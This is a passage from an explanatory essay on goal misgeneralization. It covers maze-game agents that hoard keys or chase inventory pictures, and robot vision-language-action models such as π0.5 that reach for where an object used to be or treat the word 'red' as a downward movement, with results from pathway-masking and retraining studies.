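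Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in a grid world where agents earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only with monsters present kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents whose training included situations without monsters did not have this problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests at test. Under ordinary training, agents hoarded keys unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes were of the test type. Choosing mazes by exact regret prevented hoarding at every nonzero share of test-type mazes the researchers tried. But with estimated regret, their most flexible method did worse than ordinary training. The estimate depended on the agent's best results, which were rarely good in mazes with few chests, so hoarding would have looked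 close to optimal.

Hoarding doesn't require any perceptual mistake, because the surplus keys are real keys. The pictures in the inventory are a different matter.

### The keys in the corner of the screen

The top right corner of the game's image shows the keys the agent is holding. Langosco and colleagues report that these pictures occasionally distracted the agent, which then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while chests remained unopened. They don't report how often this happened, and "trying to collect" is their interpretation. Their yellow-line agent also sometimes got stuck in a corner, so something other than the pictures may have drawn this agent there. Moving the inventory display to another corner would show whether the pictures were the attraction.

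If they were, the agent may have mistaken a picture of a key for a key it could pick up. Or its goal may always have been to reach key-like pixels, in which case it correctly identified something it wanted but couldn't reach it. It's also possible that nothing in the agent distinguished keys from pictures of keys, so it had no distinction to get wrong.

The network's design partly supports this last description. Its convolutional layers scan the whole image for the same patterns, so a detector for keys in the maze would probably also respond to similar pictures in the corner. But the agent can't have treated the two alike throughout. Near the end of a successful training episode, it would be holding its last key, with plenty of chests left in the maze but no keys. An agent that always chased key-like pixels would then have headed for the corner and lost the reward for opening another chest.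 Training therefore discouraged the agent from chasing the pictures, and even at test it did so only occasionally.

This is also evidence against a simple goal of reaching key-like pixels. The agent had probably learned to respond differently to keys in the maze and keys in the corner, but it failed to do so in some test scenes, possibly because it was holding more keys than usual. In training it could soon use each key to open one of the many chests, so it would rarely have seen a full inventory. If each key's picture attracted the agent weakly, several together might have been enough to draw it to the corner.

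On this account, it is reasonable to call the chase a mistake, because the agent's behaviour in training sets a standard for what counts as a key to collect. But nobody has recorded the network's activity during a chase, so the evidence for the account is indirect. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in another simple environment pursued a mixture of goals, often for no obvious reason. They suggest that subtle features of the scene determine which goal an agent pursues. The number of keys in the inventory could be one of these features.

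The agent spent the whole episode in the corner, but this doesn't show that it wanted the pictures very much. A person who reached for a painted key would soon notice that it didn't come off the wall. This agent, like the CoinRun agent, had no memory, so it had no record of having already tried. As long as the image stayed much the same, it would keep making much the same choices.

### A yellow ball and a red key

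In Heist, keys come in different colours, and the agent has to collect blue first, then green, then red. The agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* went for blue first about 93 per cent of the time, so an agent can learn to treat keys differently by colour. It can't learn this if every key in training has the same colour.

Suppose an agent learns to fetch a yellow key in mazes that contain no other objects. The conflict test then offers it a yellow ball and a red key. Researchers could build this test in MiniGrid, a free package of grid worlds that includes keys and balls in both colours. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) describes the package.

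Adding a yellow key and a red ball gives four objects, which make six pairs and four single-object scenes. The table shows **invented results** for two agents. Each entry is the number of runs out of 100 in which the agent reached that object first.

| Scene | Agent A (invented) | Agent B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow ball and red key (conflict test) | Ball 85, key 13, neither 2 | Ball 84, key 14, neither 2 |
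| Yellow key and red key | Yellow 86, red 12, neither 2 | Yellow 88, red 11, neither 1 |
| Yellow key and red ball | Key 85, ball 13, neither 2 | Key 90, ball 9, neither 1 |
| Yellow ball and red ball | Yellow 86, red 12, neither 2 | Yellow 85, red 12, neither 3 |
| Yellow key and yellow ball | Key 50, ball 48, neither 2 | Key 76, ball 22, neither 2 |
| Red key and red ball | Key 20, ball 19, neither 61 | Key 82, ball 13, neither 5 |
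| Yellow key alone | 97 | 97 |
| Yellow ball alone | 96 | 93 |
| Red key alone | 21 | 90 |
| Red ball alone | 20 | 24 |

The low figures don't necessarily indicate interest in an object, because agents also step on things by accident, as they did in the gem mazes. With 100 runs, the standard error of a rate near 85 per cent is about 3.6 points, so the conflict test doesn't distinguish the agents. The other scenes that pair a yellow object with a red one don't clearly distinguish them either. The agents differ most when the red key is alone or next to a red ball, and less when both objects are yellow.

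Agent B nearly always fetches the red key when no other object is present, and prefers it to the red ball. It can therefore see red keys, and it isn't only pursuing yellow things. The best remaining explanation for why it chooses the yellow ball in the conflict test is that it mistakes the ball for a key, and that the ball looks more like the key from training than a red key does. But, as with the mug robot, separate attractions to yellow and to key shapes would produce the same results.

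Agent A shows no sign of responding to shape. The hypothesis that it wants yellow things fits all its results. The hypothesis that it cannot see red keys explains why it misses the key but not why it goes to the ball, so this explanation needs a second part. The yellow key was the only object in training, so the agent may have learned to go to any object it could see. If it also relied on the green colour channel, as some of the gem agents probably did, it would miss both red keys and red balls and produce every figure in Agent A's column.

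None of the ten scenes can distinguish an agent that sees red objects but wants only yellow ones from an agent that wants any object but can't see red ones. A green key would rule out some versions of each explanation. But an agent that wants anything with green in it would still behave like one that goes to any object but sees only green.

### Published tests of shape and colour

Brown and Young ran the closest real version of this test, with crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings instead of keys and balls. The test objects also included a new colour and two new shapes. They did not test any object alone, but they did score reaching neither object. Objects scored lower on average than reaching neither, so the agents had not simply learned to go to anything they could see.

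The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Brown and Young fitted one model to all their agents. It includes a table of numbers, M, for how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If all values start at zero, an object x ends up with this share of the value of the training goal g:

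share = (sum of M over every feature of x paired with every feature of g) / (the same sum for g paired with itself)

For a red plus after training on a red cross, the entries are 4.52 for red with red, −0.41 for red with cross, 0.59 for plus with red and −1.03 for plus with cross. Their sum is about 3.7, against 12.6 for the red cross, so the red plus has 29 per cent of the goal's value. The other shares below are calculated the same way.

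| Training goal | Red plus (same colour) | Blue object of the training shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 29% | 63% |
| Red diamond | 73% | 42% |

A simplified version of the model therefore predicts that one agent will prefer a blue cross to the red plus, and that the other will prefer the red plus to a blue diamond. The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 88 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties.

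Part of the red plus's high share after training on a red diamond comes from its shape. The entry for plus with diamond is 0.90, so training on diamonds also makes plusses more attractive. The network may partly confuse the two shapes, which the agents see as drawings only 16 pixels across. That would be like mistaking a ball for a key. The agent could also tell the shapes apart and value both. The model can't distinguish these cases because it is fitted only to choices.

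Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then another. Features of the first goal usually stayed attractive after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. Retraining the yellow-key agent on red keys should therefore strengthen its preference for keys, but it might well keep going after yellow balls. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that preferences can vary greatly between seeds.

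In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick the odd one out of four objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. At test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agents tended to choose by colour. The researchers also trained other agents to predict short explanations that mentioned only one of the features. These agents chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, although the reward was the same. Each condition had three random seeds.

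The agents that chose by colour also had to reconstruct the image from the same internal state that their policy used. If the reconstructions were good enough to show shapes, the policy had access to information about shape and didn't use it, which would fit the ignored-target reading. But learning to predict explanations may have made shape easier for the policy to use, so the change in behaviour may not be only a change of preference.

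Agents that can answer questions provide another kind of evidence. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes agents trained without orange ducks, though they had seen other orange objects and ducks of other colours. In tests that included lifting an orange duck and naming its colour, they did only slightly worse than agents trained without this restriction. If Agent A could answer such questions, and correctly named the colour of a red key before fetching the yellow ball, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't see the key.

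## Robots that reach for where the object used to be

The agents in the games and mazes got their goals from training alone, but a robot that follows verbal instructions gets a new goal with each one, so it has to connect the words to something it can see. The probes in *Encoded but Not in Control* could decode the name of the requested object from such robots' internal activity, but this didn't show whether the robots had also found the object on the table. Experiments that move the object test this more directly.

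### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Developers then train it on recordings of robots and finally fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. One such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, has about 415 million parameters in its vision encoder, 2.5 billion in its language model and 428 million in its "action expert", the part that produces movements (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*).

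The vision encoder divides each camera image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. The instruction's words become tokens too, and the action expert adds tokens for the movements. In every layer, each token takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each.

The action expert starts from random numbers A and turns them into a short series of movements in ten steps:

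A ← A + δ × v

Here δ is the step size, 0.1, and v is the direction of change the network predicts from the images, the instruction and the current A. This method is called flow matching. To train the network, developers mix a demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀ and adjust the network so that v is close to a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, carries out five, and plans again from new camera images.

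Many researchers fine-tune and test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A typical instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". π0.5 completes about 97 per cent of the tasks.

### Grasping at empty air

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that such scores mostly reflect memorization, because the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by almost invisible shifts. Their benchmark changes the objects' appearance or position, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. When they moved the objects in the Goal task suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of runs, while two other models, OpenVLA and π0, failed in every run.

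Zhou and colleagues also give examples in which they replaced the target with an unrelated item, removed it, or turned the instruction into nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path each time, so it sometimes closed its gripper on the wrong item or on empty air. As with the invisible coin in CoinRun, this shows that the movement doesn't depend on seeing the target, but not whether the robot can see the target when it is there. They don't report how often this happened.

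The results for changed instructions need correcting because Chen and colleagues found a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code. In the tests with new wording or a new task, the code gave the robot the original instruction. It still scored the robot on the new task, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. If the nonsense instructions went through the same code, the robot never received them either. With the fault fixed, π0.5 succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of runs with reworded instructions, depending on the suite, but only 11 to 53 per cent of runs with a new task. The fault did not affect the tests with moved objects.

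*Encoded but Not in Control* gives more reliable evidence of how nonsense instructions affect a robot. With a random sentence in place of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the original task in 65 per cent of runs in the Object suite, but in only 12 per cent in the Goal suite. Each Object scene goes with one task, so a robot can infer the task from the scene. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The researchers also tested six real scenes, where they asked for a different object from the usual one. π0.5 moved the arm towards the usual object in 81 per cent of trials and towards the requested one in 11 per cent.

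A successor benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), adds disturbances while the robot is working, and again finds weaknesses that high standard scores hide.

### A scene shortcut and an instruction shortcut

When a robot arm returns to an object's old location, the cause could be either the scene or the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these possibilities in six models. They used five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm went even if it then dropped the object.

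They first swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five models never closed the gripper on the requested object. In 796 of their 800 runs, they closed it where that object had been during training. π0.5 also usually went to the old place, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

Next, the researchers left the scene as it was in training but asked for a different object in it, choosing scenes where that object was not in the place where the robot had learned to fetch it. For example, a robot might have learned to fetch soup from the left side of the table. The researchers then ask for soup in the scene where it learned to fetch orange juice, with the juice on the right and the soup at the back. A robot that relies on the scene will go right, one that has tied the word "soup" to a place will go left, and one that looks for the soup will go to the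 back.

| Model | Runs per test | Object moved: gripper closed on it | Object moved: closed at its old place | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed at the requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 |
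| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly used what Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut, in which the familiar scene determines the destination regardless of the instruction. The three π models mostly used the instruction shortcut, in which the instruction sends the robot to where the requested object used to be.

The result for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with *Encoded but Not in Control*, where the same model, also in the Object suite, headed for the scene's usual object in 86.5 per cent of runs after a new request. The choice of scenes may explain some of the difference. Every requested object in this suite has one of two training positions, so both shortcuts often lead to the same spot, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases. The choice of scenes can't explain all of the difference, because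 an arm following the instruction shortcut would also have gone to a third object fairly often, and that almost never happened. The two teams may also have tested differently fine-tuned copies of the model.

### Attention that follows the moved object

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could still locate the requested object by measuring attention from the tokens of its name to each patch of the main camera's image. In π0.5, when they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention that fell on its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Across nine objects, a moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch from the tokens of its own name, but 1.3 times as much from those of another object's name. In the four other models with this measurement, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

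Attention also follows the object in PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which the π models derive. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this pattern before fine-tuning on LIBERO, while π0.5 had kept it. Training on robot data therefore seems to have weakened a visual skill in two of these models.

π0.5 thus appears to find the object and then usually sends the arm somewhere else. But a network can compute a location without using it, so Zhang and colleagues intervened on the connections between the instruction and the movement.

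### Cutting two pathways

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the robot's movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, which can mark the patches that show the requested object, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues cut a pathway by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

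They ran each version 200 times with the requested object moved. They used a stricter count here, which left out runs where the object was in a position used to train another task, since the arm might have gone there because of that training. The uncut π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times by this count.

| Pathway removed | π0.5: closed on the moved object | π0.5: closed at its old place | π0: closed on the moved object | π0: closed at its old place |
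|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 0 | 197 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 0 | 126 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 0 | 198 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 2 | 128 |

Cutting the direct pathway sent the arm to the right object more than twice as often, even though the cut only takes information away from the action tokens. If π0.5 had failed to locate the moved object, losing information might have scattered the arm's movements, but it should not have helped. The network must already have held information about where the object was, and the direct pathway must have been overriding it.

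Scattered movements that happened to hit the object can't explain the increase either, because reaches fell to 4 when the researchers cut both pathways. The extra reaches depended on the image tokens having received information from the instruction. Blocking only the information from the requested object's name reduced the reaches to 0.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the image tokens from receiving any instruction and gave the action tokens an instruction for a different object. In all 50 runs of one task, the gripper closed where that object had been during training, compared with 30 runs when the action tokens received no instruction either. So the direct pathway can link an instruction to a place learned in training without help from the grounding pathway.

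In unchanged scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct pathway. In a repeat with 250 runs, it reached the object 213 times without the grounding pathway. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is where it used to be, so a conflict between them won't show up in ordinary test scores.

π0.5 therefore mostly fits the ignored-target reading, though "outweighed" might be a better word than "ignored", since the signal did bring the arm to the object in 29 runs. It resembles the maze agent that registered the cheese and still went to the corner.

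π0 gets a different verdict although its arm goes to the old place even more reliably. Cutting its direct pathway released no reaches to the moved object, and its attention didn't follow the object's name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the name in the instruction with another object's, the image tokens showing the two named objects changed less than the rest of the image, by a factor of about 0.4 to 0.5. In π0.5 they changed more, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. The evidence suggests that π0 has no usable signal connecting the name to the object's current position, which fits the unseen-target reading.

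"Unseen" here means well away from where the object used to be. In another set of scenes, π0 reached 42.5 per cent of objects that had moved by less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved farther. Once the arm is near an object, visual feedback seems able to guide the grip even if the model can't find the object from its name.

The diagnosis can also differ between objects within one model. In π0.5, attention from the name "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the bottle, and neither weakening the direct pathway nor strengthening the grounding pathway made the robot reach for the bottle when it had moved. Although the robot fetches soup and sauce equally well in familiar scenes, and its errors look the same when either has moved, it probably locates the soup but not the sauce.

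### What attention and masking can miss

Attention weights show where information could flow but are a poor guide to how much that information matters. When the cut to the direct pathway more than doubled π0.5's reaches, the action tokens' attention to the moved object hardly changed. Low attention is also weak evidence that a model hasn't detected something. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all layers and attention heads (parallel sets of weights within a layer), so the average could hide a few heads that attended strongly to the object. They also cite evidence that π0.5 carries information about target locations in some of its text tokens as well as in the image.

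Masking gives stronger evidence because it changes what the robot does. But the network was never trained with these connections missing, so masking them might do more than remove the intended information. The robot still had a high success rate in unchanged scenes, so general damage probably doesn't explain why the number of reaches fell from 29 to 0.

What each pathway contains is less certain. In π0.5, the instruction tokens have already attended to the image by the time the action tokens attend to them, so the direct pathway isn't purely verbal. The grounding pathway may also carry habits. Without its direct pathway, π0 still went to the old place in 198 of 200 runs, so something in the image tokens must have been enough to send it there. A cut that leaves behaviour unchanged therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't located the object. π0 might locate it but also have a habit, carried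 by several pathways, that is too strong for any single cut to reveal this. Several measurements support the conclusion that π0 doesn't locate the object, but it is less secure than the conclusion that π0.5 does.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

If π0.5 already locates many moved objects, it should be possible to improve its behaviour without teaching it anything. Zhang and colleagues did this with pathway-separated guidance. At each of the ten steps that turn noise into a movement, the method computes the direction v three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. Subtracting each of the altered directions from the normal one gives the contribution of each pathway, v_g for grounding and v_d for direct. The robot then uses

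v_new = v + 5 × v_g − v_d

which removes the direct pathway's contribution and adds five times the grounding pathway's. The method leaves the gripper's opening and closing alone, changes no weights and gets no outside information about where the objects are.

Across all ten Object tasks with moved objects, the share of runs in which the gripper first closed on the right object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. For the carton of milk, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 in 50 runs. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers had chosen the multipliers 5 and 1 on tasks that overlapped with the test, but in runs that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection, the share with correct reaches still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent.

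An older method strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. With this method, π0.5 reached for the moved soup in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place, because strengthening the instruction also strengthened the robot's habit of reaching there.

The gains support the different conclusions about the models. The same method produced only 6 reaches in 500 runs with π0, as expected if π0 had little grounding signal to amplify. Distance still mattered for π0.5. When objects from the Goal suite had moved more than 30 centimetres, the method raised reaches from 24 to 50 per cent. Replacing the grounding contribution with a push in the object's true direction raised them to 81 per cent. The action tokens attend less to objects farther from the gripper, so for distant objects the fault may lie partly in how the location reaches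 the action expert.

### Tracking the wrong object

Chen and colleagues looked at what π0.5 does when it fails. They ran 381 tests with altered scenes or instructions, and a person compared each run with the original task, the new task and the other tasks in the demonstrations. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69 per cent of runs, doing the original task in 200, a different demonstrated task in 59 and a mixture in 5. It did the new task, at least approximately, in 27 per cent and stopped moving coherently in only 4 per cent. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first in 91 per cent of them on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour.

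By Langosco and colleagues' definitions, most of these failures look like goal misgeneralization, since the robot's motor skills survive. The wording of the instruction also still affected which task the robot did. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal suite at once, the robot wrongly carried out some other demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs.

For nine tests in the Object suite, the researchers swapped the requested object with another, then shifted that other object 10 centimetres from the requested object's old place. The instruction stayed the same. In all nine, the robot went to the wrong object at its shifted position. A robot replaying memorized coordinates would have closed its gripper beside the object, so this robot was using its cameras to guide its grip, even though it was aiming at the wrong object.

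Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding, meaning that the instruction selects a family of movements and vision adjusts how the robot performs them. The nine tests don't show whether the robot takes the wrong object for the requested one. It might mistakenly represent the object near the familiar place as "the soup", or it might simply grip whatever it finds there. Zhang and colleagues' attention measurements weakly suggest a mistake. After a new request, π0.5's attention from the requested object's name was strongest on that object, at 4.5 times the average, but an object in its old place also received 2.3 times the average.

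Chen and colleagues also took the internal state that π0.5's action expert reads, swapped in the state from another task, and kept it there for the whole run. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the swap, but it never completed the other task. The swapped state helps determine where the arm goes. But it combines the instruction with an old view of another scene, so the result can't show whether the swap changed the robot's goal or gave it a false picture of the table.

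### Why the demonstrations can't tell two policies apart

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealized policies. Let s be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), finds that thing in the scene with a function g, and moves accordingly:

π_grounded(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

An instruction-keyed policy finds the demonstrated instruction that is most similar to the new one, k(ℓ), and performs the movement that went with it:

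π_keyed(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

If the soup was on the left in every demonstration, both policies reach left when someone asks for soup. They act differently only when the soup is somewhere else, and the demonstrations contain no such scene.

The training objective doesn't favour the grounded policy either. The best direction v that a network can predict is the average of a − a₀ over all the demonstrations that fit its inputs:

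v* = E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ]

Here a_t is the mixture of noise and demonstration, and t is the proportion of demonstration in it. If the instruction nearly determines the movement, replacing both s and ℓ with k(ℓ) barely changes this average, so an instruction-keyed network can get almost as low an error as a grounded one. The same ambiguity allowed the mug robot to seek blue things.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix the problem. Chen and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the LIBERO demonstrations. In every suite, the success rate with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate in familiar scenes.

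π0.5 doesn't exactly match either idealized policy. If it were a pure lookup, it would not have followed the shifted objects in the nine tests, and Zhang and colleagues would have had no grounding signal to amplify. It seems to contain a partial version of both policies, which produce the same actions on every demonstration.

### The same words in different scenes

To make the policies disagree during training, Chen and colleagues gave the robot pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different scenes and movements. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path of the arm to match, replayed it, and kept it only if the robot succeeded. Their method, equivariant counterfactual training, puts both members of a pair into the same update of the network and adds their ordinary errors:

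error = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

An instruction-keyed policy can't make both terms small, since it would have to produce two different movements from the same words.

The two scenes in each pair also have to look different from each other. In an early experiment, the researchers mirrored Object scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in familiar scenes fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the robot apparently couldn't distinguish the scenes well enough to choose the right one. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

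With equal training time, the full method raised π0.5's average success rate from 36 to 59 per cent with swapped objects and from 21 to 28 per cent on new tasks. The additional scenes produced most of the improvement in the swap tests. Training on both members of a pair together added another 2 to 5 points in three of the four suites.

The results were clearer on a physical arm, a UR5e, which had to put one of four objects in a box. Every version of the model was trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard version's demonstrations all used one layout, while the others' were split evenly between that layout and three mirror images of it. The researchers then tested positions that none of the layouts had included.

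| Training | Familiar layout | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so the variety of scenes must have made the difference. But this success reveals less about the original policy than Zhang and colleagues' guidance does. Guidance changed no weights, so any location it amplified was already in the network. In the simulated comparison, Chen and colleagues' training also adjusted the vision encoder. That training could have taught the robot to find objects, weakened the link between words and places, or both. Moving the coin in a few training levels repaired the CoinRun agent but left the same uncertainty.

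The training also helped only with the parts of the task that it varied. When the researchers changed the destination in the Spatial suite's instructions, the original π0.5 still put the bowl in its usual place in 29 of 30 runs, and the retrained model did so in only 3. When they changed the name of the object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that suite asks for the same black bowl, so the demonstrations had given the robot no reason to use the object's name.

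## A robot that ties the word red to a downward movement

A robot arm that reaches for the soup's old position has learned a word roughly as the name of a place. A robot can also learn a word as the name of a movement. This seems to have happened in BeTTER, a set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models introduced in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In a coffee-making task, the robot faces a red object and a blue object at different heights. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour. In training, whenever the instruction asked for red, the red object was the lower one, so the robot could learn "red" either as a colour to look for or as a signal to move down.

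The researchers then put the red object on top and asked the robot for objects by colour. They also tested the position instructions with a layout that had not appeared with those instructions in training. Every object and place was familiar, so the robot already had the movements it needed. The table shows how often three models grasped the right object.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now below) |
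|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

### Worse than guessing

GR00T-N1.6, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, followed the position words perfectly and got the colours almost completely wrong. A robot that couldn't tell the two objects apart would be right about half the time. A robot that ignored the instruction might do well on one colour, but only by doing badly on the other. If it grasps the red object with the same probability p whatever the instruction, and otherwise grasps the blue one, then

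accuracy on "red" + accuracy on "blue" = p + (1 − p) = 100%

For GR00T-N1.6 the sum is 10 per cent. The colour word must have affected which object the arm went to, and the arm nearly always went to the wrong one. The sum would also be low if the arm had often grasped nothing, but this model never missed when the instruction gave a position, and the researchers describe it as moving down in response to "red". The model can't simply have swapped the two colours, because it would then have gone to the wrong object in the training scenes too.

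The paper doesn't give the number of trials. A score of 5 per cent needs at least 20, and since every score is a multiple of 5, there may have been exactly 20 trials per score. A robot that guessed would get one or none right in only about 2 of every 100,000 sets of 20 trials. The scores of π0.5 are much weaker evidence. Its best result would be 14 correct grasps out of 20, and guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

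Being-H0.5 has a different bias, towards the upper object. The colour word still had some effect. The model took the lower object in 45 per cent of trials when asked for blue and in at most 5 per cent when asked for red. This difference is in the right direction, so the model probably connects the words with colours to some extent, but its bias towards the upper object often overrides the instruction.

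### Why π0.5 stalled

π0.5 often stopped moving early in the coffee task. The researchers suggest that it received two opposing signals. The word "red" called for a downward movement, while the red object was visibly higher up, and the two might have cancelled out until random noise tipped the arm one way.

If so, π0.5 must have registered where the red object was, because otherwise there would have been no upward signal to cancel the downward one. That means it was not guessing in the ordinary sense. This would fit the separate grounding and direct pathways that Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because conflicting signals needn't produce a standstill. A flow-matching network can settle on one of several possible movements, depending on its starting noise.

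The same model also froze when controlling a physical arm. The researchers trained it to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket, and started some tests with the lemon already there. In those tests, the camera image matched the middle of the task but the arm's resting position matched the beginning, and the arm often froze even though the mangosteen was within reach. Stalling may be a common result of conflicting cues in this model, or of unfamiliar combinations in general. Recording the predicted movement at each step of the calculation, with and without the colour word, would help distinguish these explanations.

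### The word, its referent or the aim

When GR00T-N1.6 grasps the blue object after a request for red, there are at least three places where this could have gone wrong:

- The model may have learned "red" as meaning "the lower one".
- It may have the right meaning for "red" but misidentify the blue object as red.
- It may register which object is red, while the word triggers a practised movement that ignores this information.

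The second possibility is the mistaken-target reading, a perceptual error, and the third is the ignored-target reading. The first is harder to classify. If a person had learned "red" as "the lower one", we would call it a mistake about language, because they would see both objects well and be trying to do as asked. But this robot gets its goal from the instruction, so if it has the wrong meaning for the word, it also has the wrong goal.

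The second possibility is less likely because of how the researchers trained GR00T-N1.6. They froze its vision encoder and language model during fine-tuning, because changing them had damaged what the model knew about objects and words. Only the layers that connect these parts to movement and the layers that produce movement could change, so the link between "red" and "down" must have formed there. If the frozen parts could tell a red object from a blue one before fine-tuning, they still could afterwards. The paper doesn't report a probe for this in GR00T-N1.6, but one would be straightforward to train.

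The paper itself puts more weight on damaged representations. It reports tests of cut-down versions of a vision-language model, InternVL-3.5, on pointing to objects and places from a description. Shrinking the model from 8 to 2 billion parameters lowered its score from 27.5 to 6.0. Extra training raised the score to 29.5, but it fell to 7.5 when the model received only one small image, as many robots do. These large losses may well explain some failures in cluttered scenes, but they don't explain the coffee task very well. Telling which of two objects is red is much easier than pointing precisely, and a robot with blurred vision should make random errors, not choose the wrong object 19 times out of 20.

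It is harder to tell whether the robot has learned a wrong meaning for "red" or only a movement that the word triggers. One could test this by putting both objects side by side in the upper position. If "red" only triggers a downward movement, the arm should go down to an empty spot. If "red" means "the lower object", there is no lower object to find, so the robot should hesitate or choose in some other way.

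Object names can also become tied to places, as with the moved soup. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, used ten tasks in which the target object was always either in the middle of the scene or at the top right. Whatever the target was, Li told the robots to "pick up the cream cheese" if it was in the middle and "pick up the alphabet soup" if it was at the top right. Four models still completed between 86 and 99 per cent of the tasks, although real cream cheese and soup were elsewhere in some scenes.

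### New words for shapes and colours

In 2017, well before these robots existed, Felix Hill and colleagues at DeepMind studied what artificial agents take a word to mean. They adapted a test from child psychology for agents that learned words by following instructions in a simulated three-dimensional world. They taught an agent a new word for an unfamiliar object, then offered it one object with the same shape and another with the same colour. Agents that had previously learned shape words tended to apply the new word to the object with the same shape, while those that had learned colour words applied it to the one with the same colour.

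Later tests of vision-language models, including some that used the invented names "dax" and "fep", mostly found a preference for shape. Networks in general don't seem to have this preference built in, since many vision networks learn colour more easily than shape. In the 2017 agents, at least, the preference arose partly because the instructions had made some distinctions more useful than others.

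The same idea applies to the coffee robot, which never had to separate redness from lowness in training. But the older tests would not have revealed its error, because they were designed on the assumption that a word names some property of an object, and they test only which property. An agent that had learned "dax" as a movement would still have to choose one of the two objects, so it would appear to prefer shape or colour.

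### Scenes that override instructions

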